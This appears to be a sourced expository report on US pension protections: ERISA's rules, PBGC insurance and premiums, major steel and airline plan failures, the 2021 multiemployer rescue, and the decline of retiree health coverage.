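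Pontiff, Shleifer and Weisbach (1990), in *Reversions of Excess Pension Assets after Takeovers*, looked for this in 413 takeovers. Within two years, 15.1 percent of hostile buyers had taken surplus pension assets, against 8.4 percent of friendly ones. They took them mostly from the kinds of plan where workers had the most to lose. When buyers took the surplus, it accounted for about 11 percent of the takeover premium on average. These figures give the theory limited support, since about 85 percent of hostile buyers left the surplus alone and those who took it got most of their gains elsewhere.

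Hostile buyers took pension surpluses, but sometimes the managers whom workers trusted ended the plan themselves. *The Role of Pension Plans in the Market for Corporate Control*, from the Employee Benefit Research Institute, reports that Mobil recovered $29 million from Superior Oil's plan after acquiring the company. It also notes that some companies under threat of a takeover emptied their own plans so that a raider could not use the money.

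Penalizing firms for withdrawing a safeguard can discourage them from providing it. Congress later taxed employers that took back surplus pension assets. According to the Cato Institute, the typical plan held $125 for every $100 of liabilities in 1986 but only $107 by 1995, and it blames the tax for the decline. It rules out changes in interest rates and poor investment returns as causes, but a comparison over time cannot rule out everything else that changed. The effect is still plausible, because employers have less reason to put in extra money if they will be taxed for taking it back.

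Evidence on wages and jobs is mixed. *Do Hostile Takeovers Reduce Extramarginal Wage Payments?* (Gokhale, Groshen and Neumark, 1992) used a salary survey of 133 employers in Cleveland, Cincinnati and Pittsburgh. It found that after hostile takeovers, firms whose pay rose steeply with seniority cut senior positions, as one would expect if new owners wanted to avoid paying deferred rewards. But the paper also cites Rosett (1990), which found that hostile takeovers had no discernible effect on wage growth under union contracts.

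Bhagat, Shleifer and Vishny (1990) examined 62 hostile takeover contests from 1984 to 1986 and gave more weight to consolidation within industries than to layoffs as a motive. After two to three years, raiders and similar owners held only 20 percent of the assets, and most of the rest had gone to companies that managed similar businesses. They estimated that layoffs explained 11 to 26 percent of the takeover premium, according to Gokhale and colleagues. Some new owners evidently profited by disappointing workers' expectations, but this was seldom the main reason to buy a company.

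### When breaking a promise is a fair revision

Some economists would not call many of these cases breaches. In a comment published with Shleifer and Summers's chapter, Oliver Williamson proposed that managers in protected industries overpay workers for the sake of a quiet life. Those wages cannot last when deregulation lets in new competitors. A buyer who cuts them removes a premium that depended on weak competition, and customers eventually pay lower prices. Williamson suggested testing the two accounts by checking whether wage cuts follow an increase in competition. He thought the chapter's examples fitted his explanation, and Shleifer and Summers suspected that the TWA takeover had raised efficiency overall.

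A more general reason to allow promises to be revised is that nobody can foresee every circumstance when making one, and keeping it to the letter may leave everyone worse off. Suppose a company owes its pensioners $100 million. It could pay only $40 million if it closed today, but it could survive and pay $70 million if they agreed to accept less than they are owed. If they insisted on the full sum, the company would close, they would get $30 million less, and the workers would lose their jobs. Similarly, if researchers discover that a safety test measures nothing useful, an AI company that promised to run it should be free to replace it.

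However, a company gains by claiming to be in this position when it isn't. Delta's pilots had some protection against that. When Delta first asked for large cuts in 2003, it was in better shape than American and United, and the pilots held out for more than a year while its condition worsened. They could inspect the company's finances and refuse the cuts, and when they agreed, they received stock options and other profit-sharing arrangements. Packard's retirees had far less power to bargain, and the public has no say when an AI company rewrites its policy. The argument for efficient revision is persuasive when the people who hold the promise are informed and consent to the change, but it gives much less support to a firm that decides alone that its promise has become too burdensome.

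### Distressed firms that kept their word

Firms in distress still keep some of their promises. In the airline study, a shortage of cash had no statistically significant effect on wages by itself. Airlines cut wages when they were in distress and also had an underfunded pension plan, mainly where the insurance left a large part of the pension uncovered. Delta ended its pilots' pension plan during its bankruptcy but only froze the plan for its other employees, who stopped earning further benefits. Many of the firms that Rauh studied paid their required pension contributions even though they had to cut investment to do so.

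In most of these cases, something stronger than goodwill protected the people relying on the promise, such as money already in the plan, insurance or a legal duty. Purely voluntary promises that survived distress are harder to find. The pension increases after the 1970s inflation were voluntary, but they came from employers in general, most of which were not close to failure. None of these studies counted the distressed firms that kept promises they were free to break. Kept promises also attract less attention than broken ones, so it is unknown how often voluntary promises fail under distress.

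The condition suggests that voluntary promises are likely to survive if they are cheap to keep or made to people whose cooperation the firm needs to recover. A struggling airline still needs its pilots to fly, and trust may become more valuable to a company that depends on nervous lenders. If trust were worth 13 a year to the distressed firm in the example, instead of 10, the limit would rise from 5.7 to 7.4 and the firm would keep the promise that costs 7. But the calculation treats the chance of survival as fixed, and a firm that believes it will fail unless it stops paying has a stronger reason to break its word than the calculation shows.

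## What did the 1974 pension law change?

ERISA, which President Gerald Ford signed on September 2, 1974, still let employers choose whether to offer a pension, but made it much harder for them to back out of one. An employer that offered one now had to pay off its past-service liability, let workers keep their pensions after a set period of service, and contribute if the plan ended short of money. A new federal insurer, PBGC, covered much of the remaining loss. Several of these rules were weak in 1974, and Congress did not restrict when an employer could end an underfunded plan until 1986.

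In the early 1970s, far more workers were at risk of losing pension benefits than had lost any. The Joint Committee on Internal Revenue Taxation's *Summary of Proposals for Private Pension Plan Reform* (1973) reported that only one in three employees in employer-financed plans had vested rights. Among those employees in their fifties, 58 percent had no vested rights. About a third of the 469 plans in a Senate survey held assets worth no more than half the pensions their members had earned. But in the first seven months of 1972, only 8,400 people, about 0.04 percent of workers with pension coverage, lost benefits because a plan ended. They lost an average of $2,400 each.

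The table shows the gap that each protection closed, who mainly enforces it and when it helps.

| Protection | Gap before 1974 | Main enforcer | When it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Members had to ask for reports | Labor Department | Before trouble |
| Minimum vesting | Workers could lose everything by leaving before retirement age | Internal Revenue Service (IRS) | Before trouble |
| Minimum funding | Employers could leave past-service debt unpaid indefinitely | IRS | Before trouble |
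| Separate trust | The fund could hold mostly the employer's own shares | Labor Department | Set up before trouble, pays out after failure |
| Loyalty and prudence | Penalties for misuse fell on the plan's members | Labor Department, and members who sue | Before and during trouble |
| No cuts to earned pensions | A plan's terms could let the employer reduce them | IRS, and members who sue | During trouble |
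| Limits on ending an underfunded plan | A solvent employer could end one | PBGC and bankruptcy courts | During trouble |
| Liability of the employer and its group | Members could usually claim only on the fund | PBGC | After failure |
| Insurance | Nobody made up the shortfall | PBGC | After failure |

### Before trouble starts

Federal law had required pension plans to report on their finances since 1958, but ERISA required much more. *Pension Reform Legislation of 1974* (Skolnik, 1974) lists the added requirements, including an annual audit by an independent accountant, a certified actuary's report and a summary that ordinary members could understand. Workers could also get a yearly statement of the benefits they had earned and whether those benefits had vested. Disclosure helps people who don't know that their plan is weak. It would have helped less at Studebaker, where the union had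 already seen the Packard plan fail and still agreed to slower funding.

Before ERISA, tax rules required pensions to vest only when a worker reached normal retirement age or the plan ended. ERISA gave employers a choice of three schedules. An employer could vest the whole pension after ten years and nothing before then. It could vest a quarter after five years and gradually raise the share to 100 percent after 15. Or it could vest half once a worker had at least five years' service and their age and years of service added up to 45, and the rest over the next five years. A worker who joined at 31 and left at 38 would keep nothing under the ten-year schedule, 35 percent under the gradual one and half under the one based on age. In 1986 Congress shortened the ten-year wait to five years for most plans. ERISA also made it illegal to dismiss workers to stop their pensions from vesting.

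Before ERISA, an employer had to pay each year for newly earned pensions and the interest on its past-service debt, but it never had to reduce the debt itself. At 4 percent interest, a $1,000 debt cost $40 a year indefinitely. ERISA required employers to pay off the debts of existing plans over 40 years, and those from new plans and later benefit increases over 30 years. The annual payment on the same $1,000 debt rose to about $51 on the 40-year schedule and $58 on the 30-year schedule. An employer that pays too little owes a tax of 5 percent of the shortfall, and may owe another 100 percent if it doesn't correct the shortfall within 90 days. But the government can grant waivers and longer schedules to employers in hardship, so the rule may be loosest when the plan most needs the money.

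If these rules had applied in 1959, Studebaker could still have raised pensions that year and taken 30 years to pay for the increase, but it would have needed the government's permission to postpone paying off its older debt as well. Congress revised the funding rules in 1987 and 2006. Langbein (2023) writes in *ERISA's Role in the Demise of Defined Benefit Pension Plans* that the 2006 changes left employers much less freedom over when and how much to contribute.

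Tax law already required employers that wanted tax relief to put pension money in a trust or buy insurance contracts with it. If an employer had only recorded a pension reserve in its accounts, its other creditors could have claimed the money if it went bankrupt. But a trust that held mostly the employer's shares could lose its value just as the employer failed. ERISA required trustees to diversify, and generally limited the employer's securities to 10 percent of a defined benefit plan's assets.

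The people who control the fund must also act solely in the members' interest, with the care of a prudent person, and are personally liable if they don't. Previously, if a plan made an unsecured loan to the employer's owner, the main federal penalty was the loss of the plan's tax exemption, which punished workers for a deal they had no part in. ERISA instead taxed the people who took part in the deal. The duties of loyalty and care apply to managing the fund, but ERISA did not settle when they also apply to an employer's business decisions about its plan. Langbein notes that this question has produced a large and complex body of case law.

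### When the employer wants to back out

An employer may not amend its plan to reduce pensions that workers have already earned. If a plan pays $2 a month for each year of service, someone with 20 years' service has earned a pension of $40 a month. The employer can stop giving credit for future years, as Delta did when it froze most employees' pensions, but it can't lower the $40.

The original law was much weaker when an employer wanted to end its plan. The employer owed PBGC for the insured benefits that the fund could not cover, but only up to 30 percent of the employer's net worth. Suppose a company worth $100 million had a plan with a $50 million shortfall, all of it insured. The company could end the plan, pay PBGC $30 million and stay in business, leaving PBGC to cover the other $20 million. Any employer whose insured shortfall exceeded 30 percent of its net worth therefore had a reason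 to end its plan.

Congress restricted this in the Single-Employer Pension Plan Amendments Act of 1986, which created the tests of financial distress that an employer must meet to end an underfunded plan. Congress amended the tests in 1987 and 1994, and removed the 30 percent limit during the 1980s. According to the Congressional Research Service, an employer that uses bankruptcy to meet the tests must show that every company in its controlled group is also in bankruptcy proceedings. A controlled group is a set of companies under common ownership, typically of at least 80 percent, and its members share liability for the shortfall. A parent company therefore can't leave the pension debt with one failing subsidiary and keep the profitable ones.

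Studebaker could not have met the bankruptcy tests in 1963, because it was still in business and owned profitable companies. It might have argued instead that its pension costs had become unreasonably burdensome solely because its workforce had shrunk. That argument might have succeeded, but PBGC would have decided, and Studebaker would still have owed money for the shortfall.

PBGC can also seek to end a plan against the employer's wishes, for example if the employer has not made the minimum contributions or the plan will be unable to pay pensions when due.

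### After the plan fails

PBGC insures only vested pensions, and only up to a limit. In 1974 the limit was $750 a month or the worker's average wage over their five best-paid consecutive years, whichever was lower. For plans that end in 2026, the limit is $93,477 a year for someone who retires at 65. The 59-year-old Studebaker worker's pension of $67.50 a month would have been well within even the original limit.

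Like Hartke's first bill, ERISA guarded against last-minute benefit increases, but it phased in coverage for new plans and new benefits at 20 percent a year instead of requiring a three-year wait. Studebaker last raised its pensions in 1961, three years before the plan ended, so under this rule PBGC would have covered about 60 percent of that increase.

PBGC's money comes from premiums, investment returns, the assets of failed plans and whatever it recovers from those plans' employers. ERISA originally allowed it to borrow up to $100 million from the Treasury, but under the same law the United States is not liable for PBGC's debts. Congress could therefore let PBGC run short of money.

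### What the insurance costs

The premium began at $1 a year for each member, a rate Wooten calls "wildly optimistic." It rose to $2.60 in 1977 and $19 in 1991, and PBGC's *Premium rates* puts it at $111 for 2026. Underfunded plans pay a second charge, which rose from $9 for each $1,000 of unfunded vested benefits in 2013 to $52 in 2023. The SECURE 2.0 Act of 2022 froze the rate there, according to Chief Investment Officer's *PBGC Unveils 2026 Premiums With Modest Adjustments* (2025). The cap on this charge, now $751 per member, still rises with average wages.

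The 2026 premium is therefore

**$111 × members + the smaller of ($52 × underfunding ÷ $1,000) and ($751 × members).**

A plan with 1,000 members and $10 million of underfunding pays charges of $111,000 and $520,000, for a total of $631,000. If the underfunding doubles to $20 million, the cap holds the second charge to $751,000 instead of $1.04 million, so the total rises only 37 percent, to $862,000.

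The cap takes effect at about $14.4 million of underfunding. Below that point, every $1,000 the employer adds to the fund saves it $52 a year in premiums, which gives it an incentive to close the gap. That incentive disappears above the cap, where the employer with the $20 million shortfall would have to contribute about $5.6 million before its premium fell at all.

The formula also leaves out the employer's risk of failure. Suppose two employers each have a plan with 1,000 members and a $10 million shortfall, but one has a 1 percent chance of failing this year and the other a 20 percent chance. If PBGC recovered nothing from either, its expected losses would be $100,000 and $2 million, yet both employers pay $631,000 in premiums. The Bureau of the Budget had made the same objection to Senator Hartke's insurance bill in 1966. One reason to accept this flaw is that a premium based on the risk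 of failure would rise just as an employer ran out of cash, and could help bankrupt it.

Langbein, a legal historian at Yale, calls the insurance system a tax that falls mostly on healthy plans and subsidizes weak ones. That was a fair description of the flat $1 premium, but it is less accurate now that plans also pay a charge on underfunding. In fiscal year 2025, that charge raised $2.24 billion and the flat charge raised $1.89 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. The description is still partly right because many underfunded plans belong to strong companies that are unlikely to default.

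The Deficit Reduction Act of 2005 also requires some employers that end an underfunded plan to pay $1,250 per member each year for three years, or $3.75 million in total for a plan with 1,000 members. The charge can deter a company that expects to survive bankruptcy, but not one that is closing for good.

### Why the law took ten years

According to JURIST's *ERISA History Archives*, President Kennedy set up a committee on private pensions in March 1962. The committee issued its final report in January 1965, and Senator Javits introduced his bill two years later. Congress took another seven years to pass a law.

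One reason was that the existing rules suited many of the people who ran pension plans. University of California Press, which published Wooten's history of the law, describes "strong opposition from business and organized labor." Federal law had left employers and unions great freedom to design their plans, and new standards would restrict that freedom. The United Auto Workers had asked for insurance, but not every union shared its position.

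Opponents of regulation also warned that strict standards would give the many employers who offered no pension another excuse not to offer one, according to an account published by the IFEBP, an association for people who run benefit plans. Cost estimates gave this warning some support. The vesting rules in the strictest of the main Senate bills would have raised costs by 5 to 53 percent for plans that offered no early vesting, but those plans covered only 23 percent of pension plan members. Costs would have risen by 1 to 8 percent for plans with moderate vesting, which covered more than half of all members.

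Insurance was still in dispute in 1973. Two leading Senate bills included it, but the Nixon administration's bill did not. The bills also differed on who should enforce the new standards. The Senate labor committee wanted the Labor Department to enforce them through the courts, while the administration preferred the IRS, which could withdraw a plan's tax relief. The Joint Committee on Internal Revenue Taxation warned that two agencies would duplicate each other's inspections and might reach opposite conclusions. Its staff worked for Congress's tax-writers, so they were hardly neutral, but the warning was reasonable. The final law still split enforcement between the two agencies, broadly as the table above shows.

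By 1974 large companies also wanted a federal law because, according to IFEBP's *Looking Back on ERISA's Journey*, they feared having to follow different benefit rules in every state. ERISA overrode most state laws on the subject. The drafters wanted to get the bill to the House before President Nixon's expected impeachment. Both chambers passed it with overwhelming support, according to Mamorsky's *ERISA at 50*.

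### Rules for a promise nobody has to make

None of these protections requires a firm to offer a pension. The three main Senate bills of 1973 left that choice to employers, and so did the final law. Skolnik estimated that private plans covered 30 million workers, almost half the private workforce. For workers without a plan, ERISA offered mainly a tax break on savings of up to $1,500 a year in an individual retirement account.

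The main argument for leaving pensions voluntary was that Social Security already gave nearly everyone a basic retirement income, so the law could concentrate on making private pensions fairer to the workers who had them. Langbein doubts that employers should have so much influence over whether their workers can save for retirement with a tax advantage. He also argues that ERISA made offering a pension much riskier for employers, who could no longer limit their liability to what the fund held. He blames the law for much of the later decline in defined benefit plans.

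Employers could avoid that risk by not promising a pension, and only making pensions compulsory would have prevented this. A commission appointed by President Carter recommended compulsory pensions in 1981, as an addition to Social Security. Carter had lost the election by the time it reported, and later administrations ignored the proposal.

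## Which US pension protections held when large firms failed?

Money already in the pension trust protected workers best when large firms failed, and federal insurance made up most of the shortfall. But the federal insurer, the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC), covers single-employer plans separately from plans that many employers share, and the program for shared plans was heading for insolvency when Congress rescued it in 2021.

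### Why insurance tempts a weak employer

An employer that can pass a pension shortfall to an insurer holds something like a put option, the right to sell an asset at a fixed price no matter how little it is worth. The economists William Sharpe (1976) and Jack Treynor (1977) analyzed pensions this way soon after ERISA became law.

Suppose a plan has promised pensions worth 100, and its investments will turn out to be worth either 120 or 60, with equal odds. At 120, the employer keeps the plan and benefits from the surplus of 20, for example by contributing less in later years. At 60, it hands the plan to the insurer and escapes a shortfall of 40. The option is therefore worth

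**the larger of (100 − assets) and 0,**

which is nothing in the good case, 40 in the bad case and 20 on average.

This rewards employers for taking risks. If the plan had held safe bonds worth 90, the employer could have passed the shortfall of 10 to the insurer and neither gained nor lost. The risky investments are also worth 90 on average, but the employer gains 20 from them half the time and loses nothing the other half. Its average gain of 10 comes from the insurer, whose average cost rises from 10 to 20.

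Harrison and Sharpe explain that, taxes aside, a plan's funding and investments need not affect shareholders' wealth if whoever bears the risk of default responds rationally. For example, workers in a risky plan might demand higher wages. An insurer that charges every plan the same premium, as PBGC did at first, doesn't respond to that risk.

The option is most valuable to a company with little net worth. The original law limited what a company owed PBGC to 30 percent of its net worth. In the bad case above, a company worth 200 would have owed the whole 40 and gained nothing, while a company worth 20 would have owed 6 and escaped the other 34. *Pension Fund Financial Planning*, a paper from the law's early years, warned that ending a plan could be traumatic for a firm that meant to stay in business.

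The early models were also simpler than real pension plans. According to *Corporate Pension Policy and the Value of PBGC Insurance*, Sharpe and Treynor both modeled a single period, and in Treynor's model the plan automatically ended at the end of that period. Real employers could end a plan later or not at all.

Romaniuk (2019) calls the evidence mixed on whether employers actually took more risk because of the insurance. *Funding and Asset Allocation in Corporate Pension Plans* found several signs that a firm's finances influenced its pension decisions. For instance, less profitable firms tended to use higher discount rates, which make future pensions look cheaper. That fits the theory that insurance encourages risk, but a firm short of cash might do the same without any insurance.

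### LTV's replacement plans

The steelmaker LTV filed for bankruptcy in 1986. In January 1987 the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC), the federal pension insurer, ended three of LTV's pension plans, which were about $2.3 billion short. Insurance covered roughly $2.1 billion of that. LTV then agreed with the steelworkers' union to set up replacement plans that would give members much of what the insurance left out, which made the option of leaving pension shortfalls to PBGC more valuable.

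In the example above, suppose the insurance covers 30 of the 40 shortfall and workers lose the other 10. Their union has good reason to fight the termination. If the employer promises to make up the 10 through a new plan, the union has little reason to fight it, and the employer still avoids paying 30.

PBGC ordered LTV to take its old plans back. In *PBGC v. LTV Corp.* (1990), the Supreme Court upheld PBGC's power to do so, which made it much riskier for employers to use the insurance as a subsidy for a new plan. The ruling left LTV with the debt, but the company went bankrupt again in 2000, and its plans began to end in 2002. PBGC was left with a second shortfall of $2.1 billion, about as large as the first before adjusting for inflation.

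### Steel and airline collapses

PBGC's *Pension Insurance Data Tables 2024* report a total shortfall of $55.8 billion in the 5,171 single-employer plans that PBGC has taken over since 1975. Ten firms account for 48 percent of that shortfall. PBGC (2019) also studied what workers lost in 500 of these plans. The table combines both sources for five of the largest failures.

| Firm and when its plans ended | Shortfall | Plan studied | Members who lost part of their pension | Their average loss |
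|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTV Steel, 2002–04 | $2.1 billion | Hourly workers | 58% | 21% |
| Bethlehem Steel, 2002 | $3.7 billion | Company plan | 19% | 22% |
| US Airways, 2003 and 2005 | $2.7 billion | Pilots | 90% | 53% |
| United Airlines, 2004–05 | $7.3 billion | Pilots | 70% | 26% |
| | | Ground employees | 71% | 20% |
| Delta Air Lines, 2006 | $1.7 billion | Pilots | 58% | 30% |

Bethlehem went bankrupt in 2001, and PBGC ended its pension plan in December 2002. A new company, International Steel Group, then bought the mills without the pension debt. Bethlehem's last filing before the plan ended reported that it was 84 percent funded, but at the end the plan held only about 45 percent of what it owed. Share prices had fallen, and the rules let employers value pensions as if the plan would continue, although ending a plan costs more, partly because workers who lose their jobs retire early.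 Members had received regular reports, but these gave them little idea of how much they could lose.

United entered bankruptcy in 2002, and in a 2005 settlement PBGC took over all four of its pension plans in return for notes and shares in the reorganized company. The Congressional Research Service notes that PBGC can end a plan by agreement with the employer, so United did not have to prove in court that it met the tests of financial distress. United, like Studebaker, stayed in business after failing to keep its pension promise, but most of its workers had an insurer to pay the larger part of their pensions, which Studebaker's workers did not.

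Rivals did seek relief, although United was not the first airline to drop its pensions. US Airways had ended its pilots' plan in 2003 and its other plans in early 2005. Delta and Northwest both filed for bankruptcy in September 2005, four months after a court approved United's settlement. In 2006 Congress gave airlines more time to make up their pension shortfalls, up to 17 years if they froze their plans. An airline that accepted this relief and ended its plan within five years owed a termination charge of $2,500 per member a year, twice the usual rate.

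United's influence on its rivals is hard to separate from the effects of expensive fuel and cheap fares, which were hurting all the older airlines. But competing with an airline that had shed $7.3 billion of pension debt made it harder for the others to keep paying theirs. The relief may have helped stop more airlines from ending their plans. Northwest kept its plans, and Delta kept the one for its other employees. When American Airlines went bankrupt in 2011 and tried to end its plans, PBGC objected and the airline froze them instead.

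Pilots lost the most because they had large pensions and retired early. Until 2007, federal rules made airline pilots stop flying at 60, and the insurance limit is lower for people who start their pensions younger. For plans that end in 2026, the limit is $60,760 a year at 60, about a third less than at 65.

Steelworkers and car-parts workers more often lost the extra payments their plans made to early retirees. PBGC gives the example of a woman who retires at 60 with a pension of $750 a month, plus a supplement of $400 a month until she is 62. The insurance never pays her more than the $1,000 a month she would have received by waiting until 65, so she loses $150 a month for two years and nothing after that.

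The car-parts maker Delphi's pension plans ended in 2009. Most members of the hourly workers' plan had a separate contract under which General Motors, Delphi's former parent, paid the benefits that federal pension insurance did not cover. Salaried workers had no such contract, and 5,700 of the 19,800 in their plan lost an average of 19 percent of their benefits. The hourly workers' protection depended on General Motors being able to pay, and General Motors itself needed a government rescue that year.

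### What the reforms tightened

The 1986 reforms and later amendments closed off the cheapest way for solvent companies to shed their pension obligations, but they did not help PBGC recover a larger share of its losses. PBGC recovered 22 cents per dollar of shortfall on plans that ended between 1975 and 1984, but only 14 cents on plans that ended later.

The likely reason is that solvent employers stopped ending underfunded plans, so most of the remaining cases were bankruptcies. PBGC cannot place a lien on a bankrupt company's property, so it has to seek payment alongside the other creditors. If the reforms worked, they helped workers whose employers kept their plans, and PBGC's figures on failed plans don't include those workers.

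The Pension Protection Act of 2006 tightened funding rules by generally requiring employers to make up shortfalls within seven years. Congress extended this to 15 years in 2021, which suggests that funding rules are hard to maintain once many employers find them expensive.

The 2006 law also protected the insurance fund at workers' expense. If an employer is bankrupt when its plan ends, PBGC now applies the guarantee limits from the date of the bankruptcy filing. United filed in 2002 and ended its plans more than two years later, so this rule would have given its workers the lower 2002 limits and less cover for recent pension increases. The law also phased in the insurance for special plant-closing benefits over five years. Both changes discourage last-minute increases, but workers who had no say in those increases can also lose money.

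### What workers received

Most workers in failed plans received their full vested pensions. In PBGC's study of 1.14 million people whose plans ended between 1988 and 2012, 84 percent did. The other 187,000 lost an average of 24 percent, and fewer than 1 percent of all members lost more than half. At Studebaker, vested workers below retirement age had lost about 85 percent.

Ten plans accounted for 89 percent of the losses. In the airline, steel and car-parts industries, 27 percent of members lost something, compared with 3 percent elsewhere. Thirty percent of people still working when their plan ended lost part of their pensions, compared with 19 percent of retirees. The study left out workers who had not yet vested, so the true share who lost something was higher.

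### Two insurance funds

Multiemployer plans cover union members who work for different companies in an industry such as trucking or construction. The table compares their insurance with the insurance for single-employer plans.

| | Single-employer program | Multiemployer program |
|---|---|---|
| People covered, fiscal 2025 | 18.4 million | 11.1 million |
| Premium per member, 2026 | $111, plus a charge on underfunding | $40 |
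| Highest insured pension | $93,477 a year at 65 | $12,870 a year after 30 years' service |
| When PBGC pays | When an underfunded plan ends | When a plan runs out of money |
| Largest deficit, fiscal 2010–25 | $29.1 billion (2012) | $65.2 billion (2019) |
| Surplus at the end of fiscal 2025 | $62.2 billion | $2.6 billion |

PBGC's single-employer program recovered from heavy losses. The steel and airline failures turned a surplus of $7.7 billion in 2001 into a deficit of $23.3 billion by 2004. PBGC kept paying pensions because its debts came due over decades, which gave Congress time to raise premiums. Good investment returns and fewer plan failures also helped the program recover. From 2021 to 2025 it collected $23.6 billion in premiums, while newly failed plans added only $1.3 billion in shortfalls.

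In *Boosting DB Pensions in the Private Sector* (2024), the National Institute on Retirement Security, a research group, asks Congress to consider lowering PBGC premiums. Recent figures support that request. PBGC's insurance fund has a far larger surplus today than it had just before the steel industry collapsed. PBGC has also tested the fund against a large fall in share prices combined with many bankruptcies, and found that it would remain in surplus.

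The multiemployer program promised much less and still could not pay its way. Its guarantee covers the first $11 of a worker's monthly pension rate per year of service, and three quarters of the next $33. After 30 years the most it can pay is

**30 × ($11 + 0.75 × $33) = $1,072.50 a month, or $12,870 a year.**

A trucker whose multiemployer plan pays $60 a month for each year of service would have a pension of $21,600 a year after 30 years. The plan's insurance would cover about 60 percent of that, while a single-employer plan's insurance would cover all of it for someone retiring at 65. Congress has never linked the limit on multiemployer insurance to wages or prices, so its value falls every year.

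The program failed partly because its premium was low and did not rise with a plan's underfunding. The program collected $426 million in premiums in 2025. At that rate, it would have needed about 150 years to pay off its 2020 deficit of $63.7 billion.

PBGC also stepped in too late. It can end a weak single-employer plan and take over the remaining assets, but it waits to help a multiemployer plan until the plan is insolvent and has no assets left to help cover the cost. It then lends the plan money that it doesn't expect to get back.

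Sharing a plan also spread the damage from one company's failure. An employer that leaves owes part of the plan's shortfall, but a bankrupt one often can't pay, so the remaining employers must support its retirees as well as their own. That raises their costs and gives them a reason to leave too. A few very large plans made the risk worse. When several of them looked likely to fail, the program's deficit rose from $8.3 billion to $42.4 billion in one year.

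PBGC forecast that the program would run out of money between 2025 and 2027. After that, it could have paid only what premiums brought in, leaving most members with less than $2,000 a year, according to the legislative tracking service Legis1. In 2021 Congress agreed to give the weakest plans enough money to pay full pensions through 2051. PBGC estimated that this would cost $74 billion to $91 billion, and by May 2026 it had approved $77.9 billion for plans covering 1.8 million people.

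The plans don't have to repay the money, and their members receive their full pensions. United's pilots still have reduced pensions, even though their insurance fund now has ample money. Under ERISA, the United States was not liable for PBGC's debts, and two senior Republicans on the House labor committee called the rescue an "ill-conceived taxpayer-funded bailout."

Workers could not have counted on the rescue, because it was a political decision. Some plans are still seeking a share. A federal appeals court ruled in April 2025 that a plan could qualify even if it had already ended. According to PBGC's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), the government asked the Supreme Court to review that decision. In September 2026, Law360's *PBGC Accused Of Mismanaging Pension Bailout Program* reported that 22 such plans had accused PBGC of unlawfully keeping them from $450 million by leaving them on a waitlist.

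### Did the rules drive employers away?

Most employers eventually stopped offering defined benefit plans. *Retirement Plans*, a November 2026 report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the share of private-sector workers in a single-employer defined benefit plan fell from about 27 percent in 1975 to about 5 percent in 2023. The people GAO consulted blamed higher costs, unpredictable finances and changes in the labor market, including the decline of the unions that used to negotiate for pensions.

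Langbein's best evidence for blaming ERISA is that 83 percent of state and local government employees, whose plans are exempt from the law, were still in defined benefit plans in 2018. But governments also differ from companies in that they rarely close, they can raise taxes and many of their workers belong to unions. Their plans were also underfunded by at least $1 trillion, which shows that leaving pension funding unregulated has dangers as well as appeal.

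The timing doesn't settle whether ERISA drove employers away from defined benefit plans. These plans still covered about 85 percent of private employees with any pension into the early 1980s, so employers did not rush to leave when the law passed. Employers ended about 29,000 fully funded plans in 1980–84 and nearly 49,000 in 1985–89, when Congress was tightening the law. But during the 1980s employers also gained a popular alternative in the 401(k) plan, a savings account that promises no set pension.

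Regulation probably sped up a decline that had several other causes, but this evidence can't show by how much. Some employers are now offering pensions again. In *Pensions Make a Selective Comeback*, Lee (2026) reports that the newer plans reduce the employer's funding risk and leave more of the investment risk with workers.

### Ranking the protections

Plan funding protected pensions more than insurance or recoveries from employers did. The Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC) owed $121.2 billion in pensions to members of the single-employer plans it took over. The plans' own assets covered 54 percent of that, insurance 39 percent and recoveries from employers 7 percent. About 196,000 other plans ended with enough money to pay all their members, or 38 for each plan that PBGC took over.

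Single-employer insurance comes next because it was often the only protection left once both the fund and the company had run out of money. It ranks below funding because it relied on the plans' assets, without which PBGC would have needed more than twice as much money. The multiemployer program shows how badly insurance can work when premiums are low and the insurer has to wait until a plan's money is gone.

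The limits on ending a plan and the liability of the employer's whole corporate group rank third. The 7 percent that PBGC recovered understates their value, because they work mainly by stopping solvent companies from abandoning their plans. They also helped PBGC return LTV's plans to the company and preserve American's. They gave little protection when the company had nothing left, as at Bethlehem, or when PBGC agreed to a settlement, as at United.

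Disclosure protected workers least in these cases, because those who learned that their plan was weak could seldom do much about it. Vesting is harder to rank, because it added no money to a failed plan, but workers without it had no claim on pension insurance.

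## What happened to the retirement promises the law left voluntary?

Many employers that promised pensions also promised to pay for health insurance in retirement, often to the same workers. ERISA's vesting and funding rules applied to the pensions but not to the health insurance, which no federal insurer guaranteed. The share of large employers offering retiree health insurance has since fallen by more than half, and courts have let some employers cut it for people who had already retired.

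Employer health insurance for retirees matters most to people who stop work before 65, when Medicare, the federal health program for older people, begins. After 65, it helps with costs that Medicare doesn't pay. In 1988, 43 percent of Americans aged 40 and over had retiree coverage through their own or a spouse's employer (Davis 1991, *Retiree Health Benefits*).

The table compares the two promises under current law.

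| | Pension already earned | Retiree health insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Must it vest? | Yes, after a set period of service | Only if the employer agrees |
| Must the employer save for it in advance? | Yes | No |
| Is there a federal insurer? | Yes, up to a limit | No |
| Can a solvent employer cut it after the worker retires? | No | Yes, unless a contract forbids it |

### How far the coverage fell

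Among firms with 200 or more workers that insure their current employees, the share offering retiree health coverage fell from 66 percent in 1988 to 34 percent in 2006 and 23 percent in 2015, according to the *2015 Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2015) from KFF, a health policy research organization. In 2025 the share was 27 percent, according to KFF's *Employer Health Benefits Survey 2025 Annual Survey* (2025).

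The small rise since 2015 may not be a recovery, because in 2019 KFF began telling firms to answer yes even if they covered only existing retirees. The 1988 figure is also less certain than it looks. KFF's *Employer Health Benefits 2013 Annual Survey* (2013) notes that it comes from a different survey, by the Health Insurance Association of America. But KFF's *2017 Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2017) shows a decline within KFF's own surveys too, from 40 percent in 1999 to 25 percent in 2017.

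Private companies have moved further away from the promise than the overall figure suggests. In 2025 only 13 percent of large for-profit firms offered retiree coverage, compared with 63 percent of large public employers. New hires are even less likely to get it. Mercer, a benefits consultancy, reports in *The surprising impact of offering retiree medical benefits* (2025) that in 2023 only 17 percent of employers with 500 or more workers had a plan for early retirees that new hires could join.

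### "For your lifetime," subject to change

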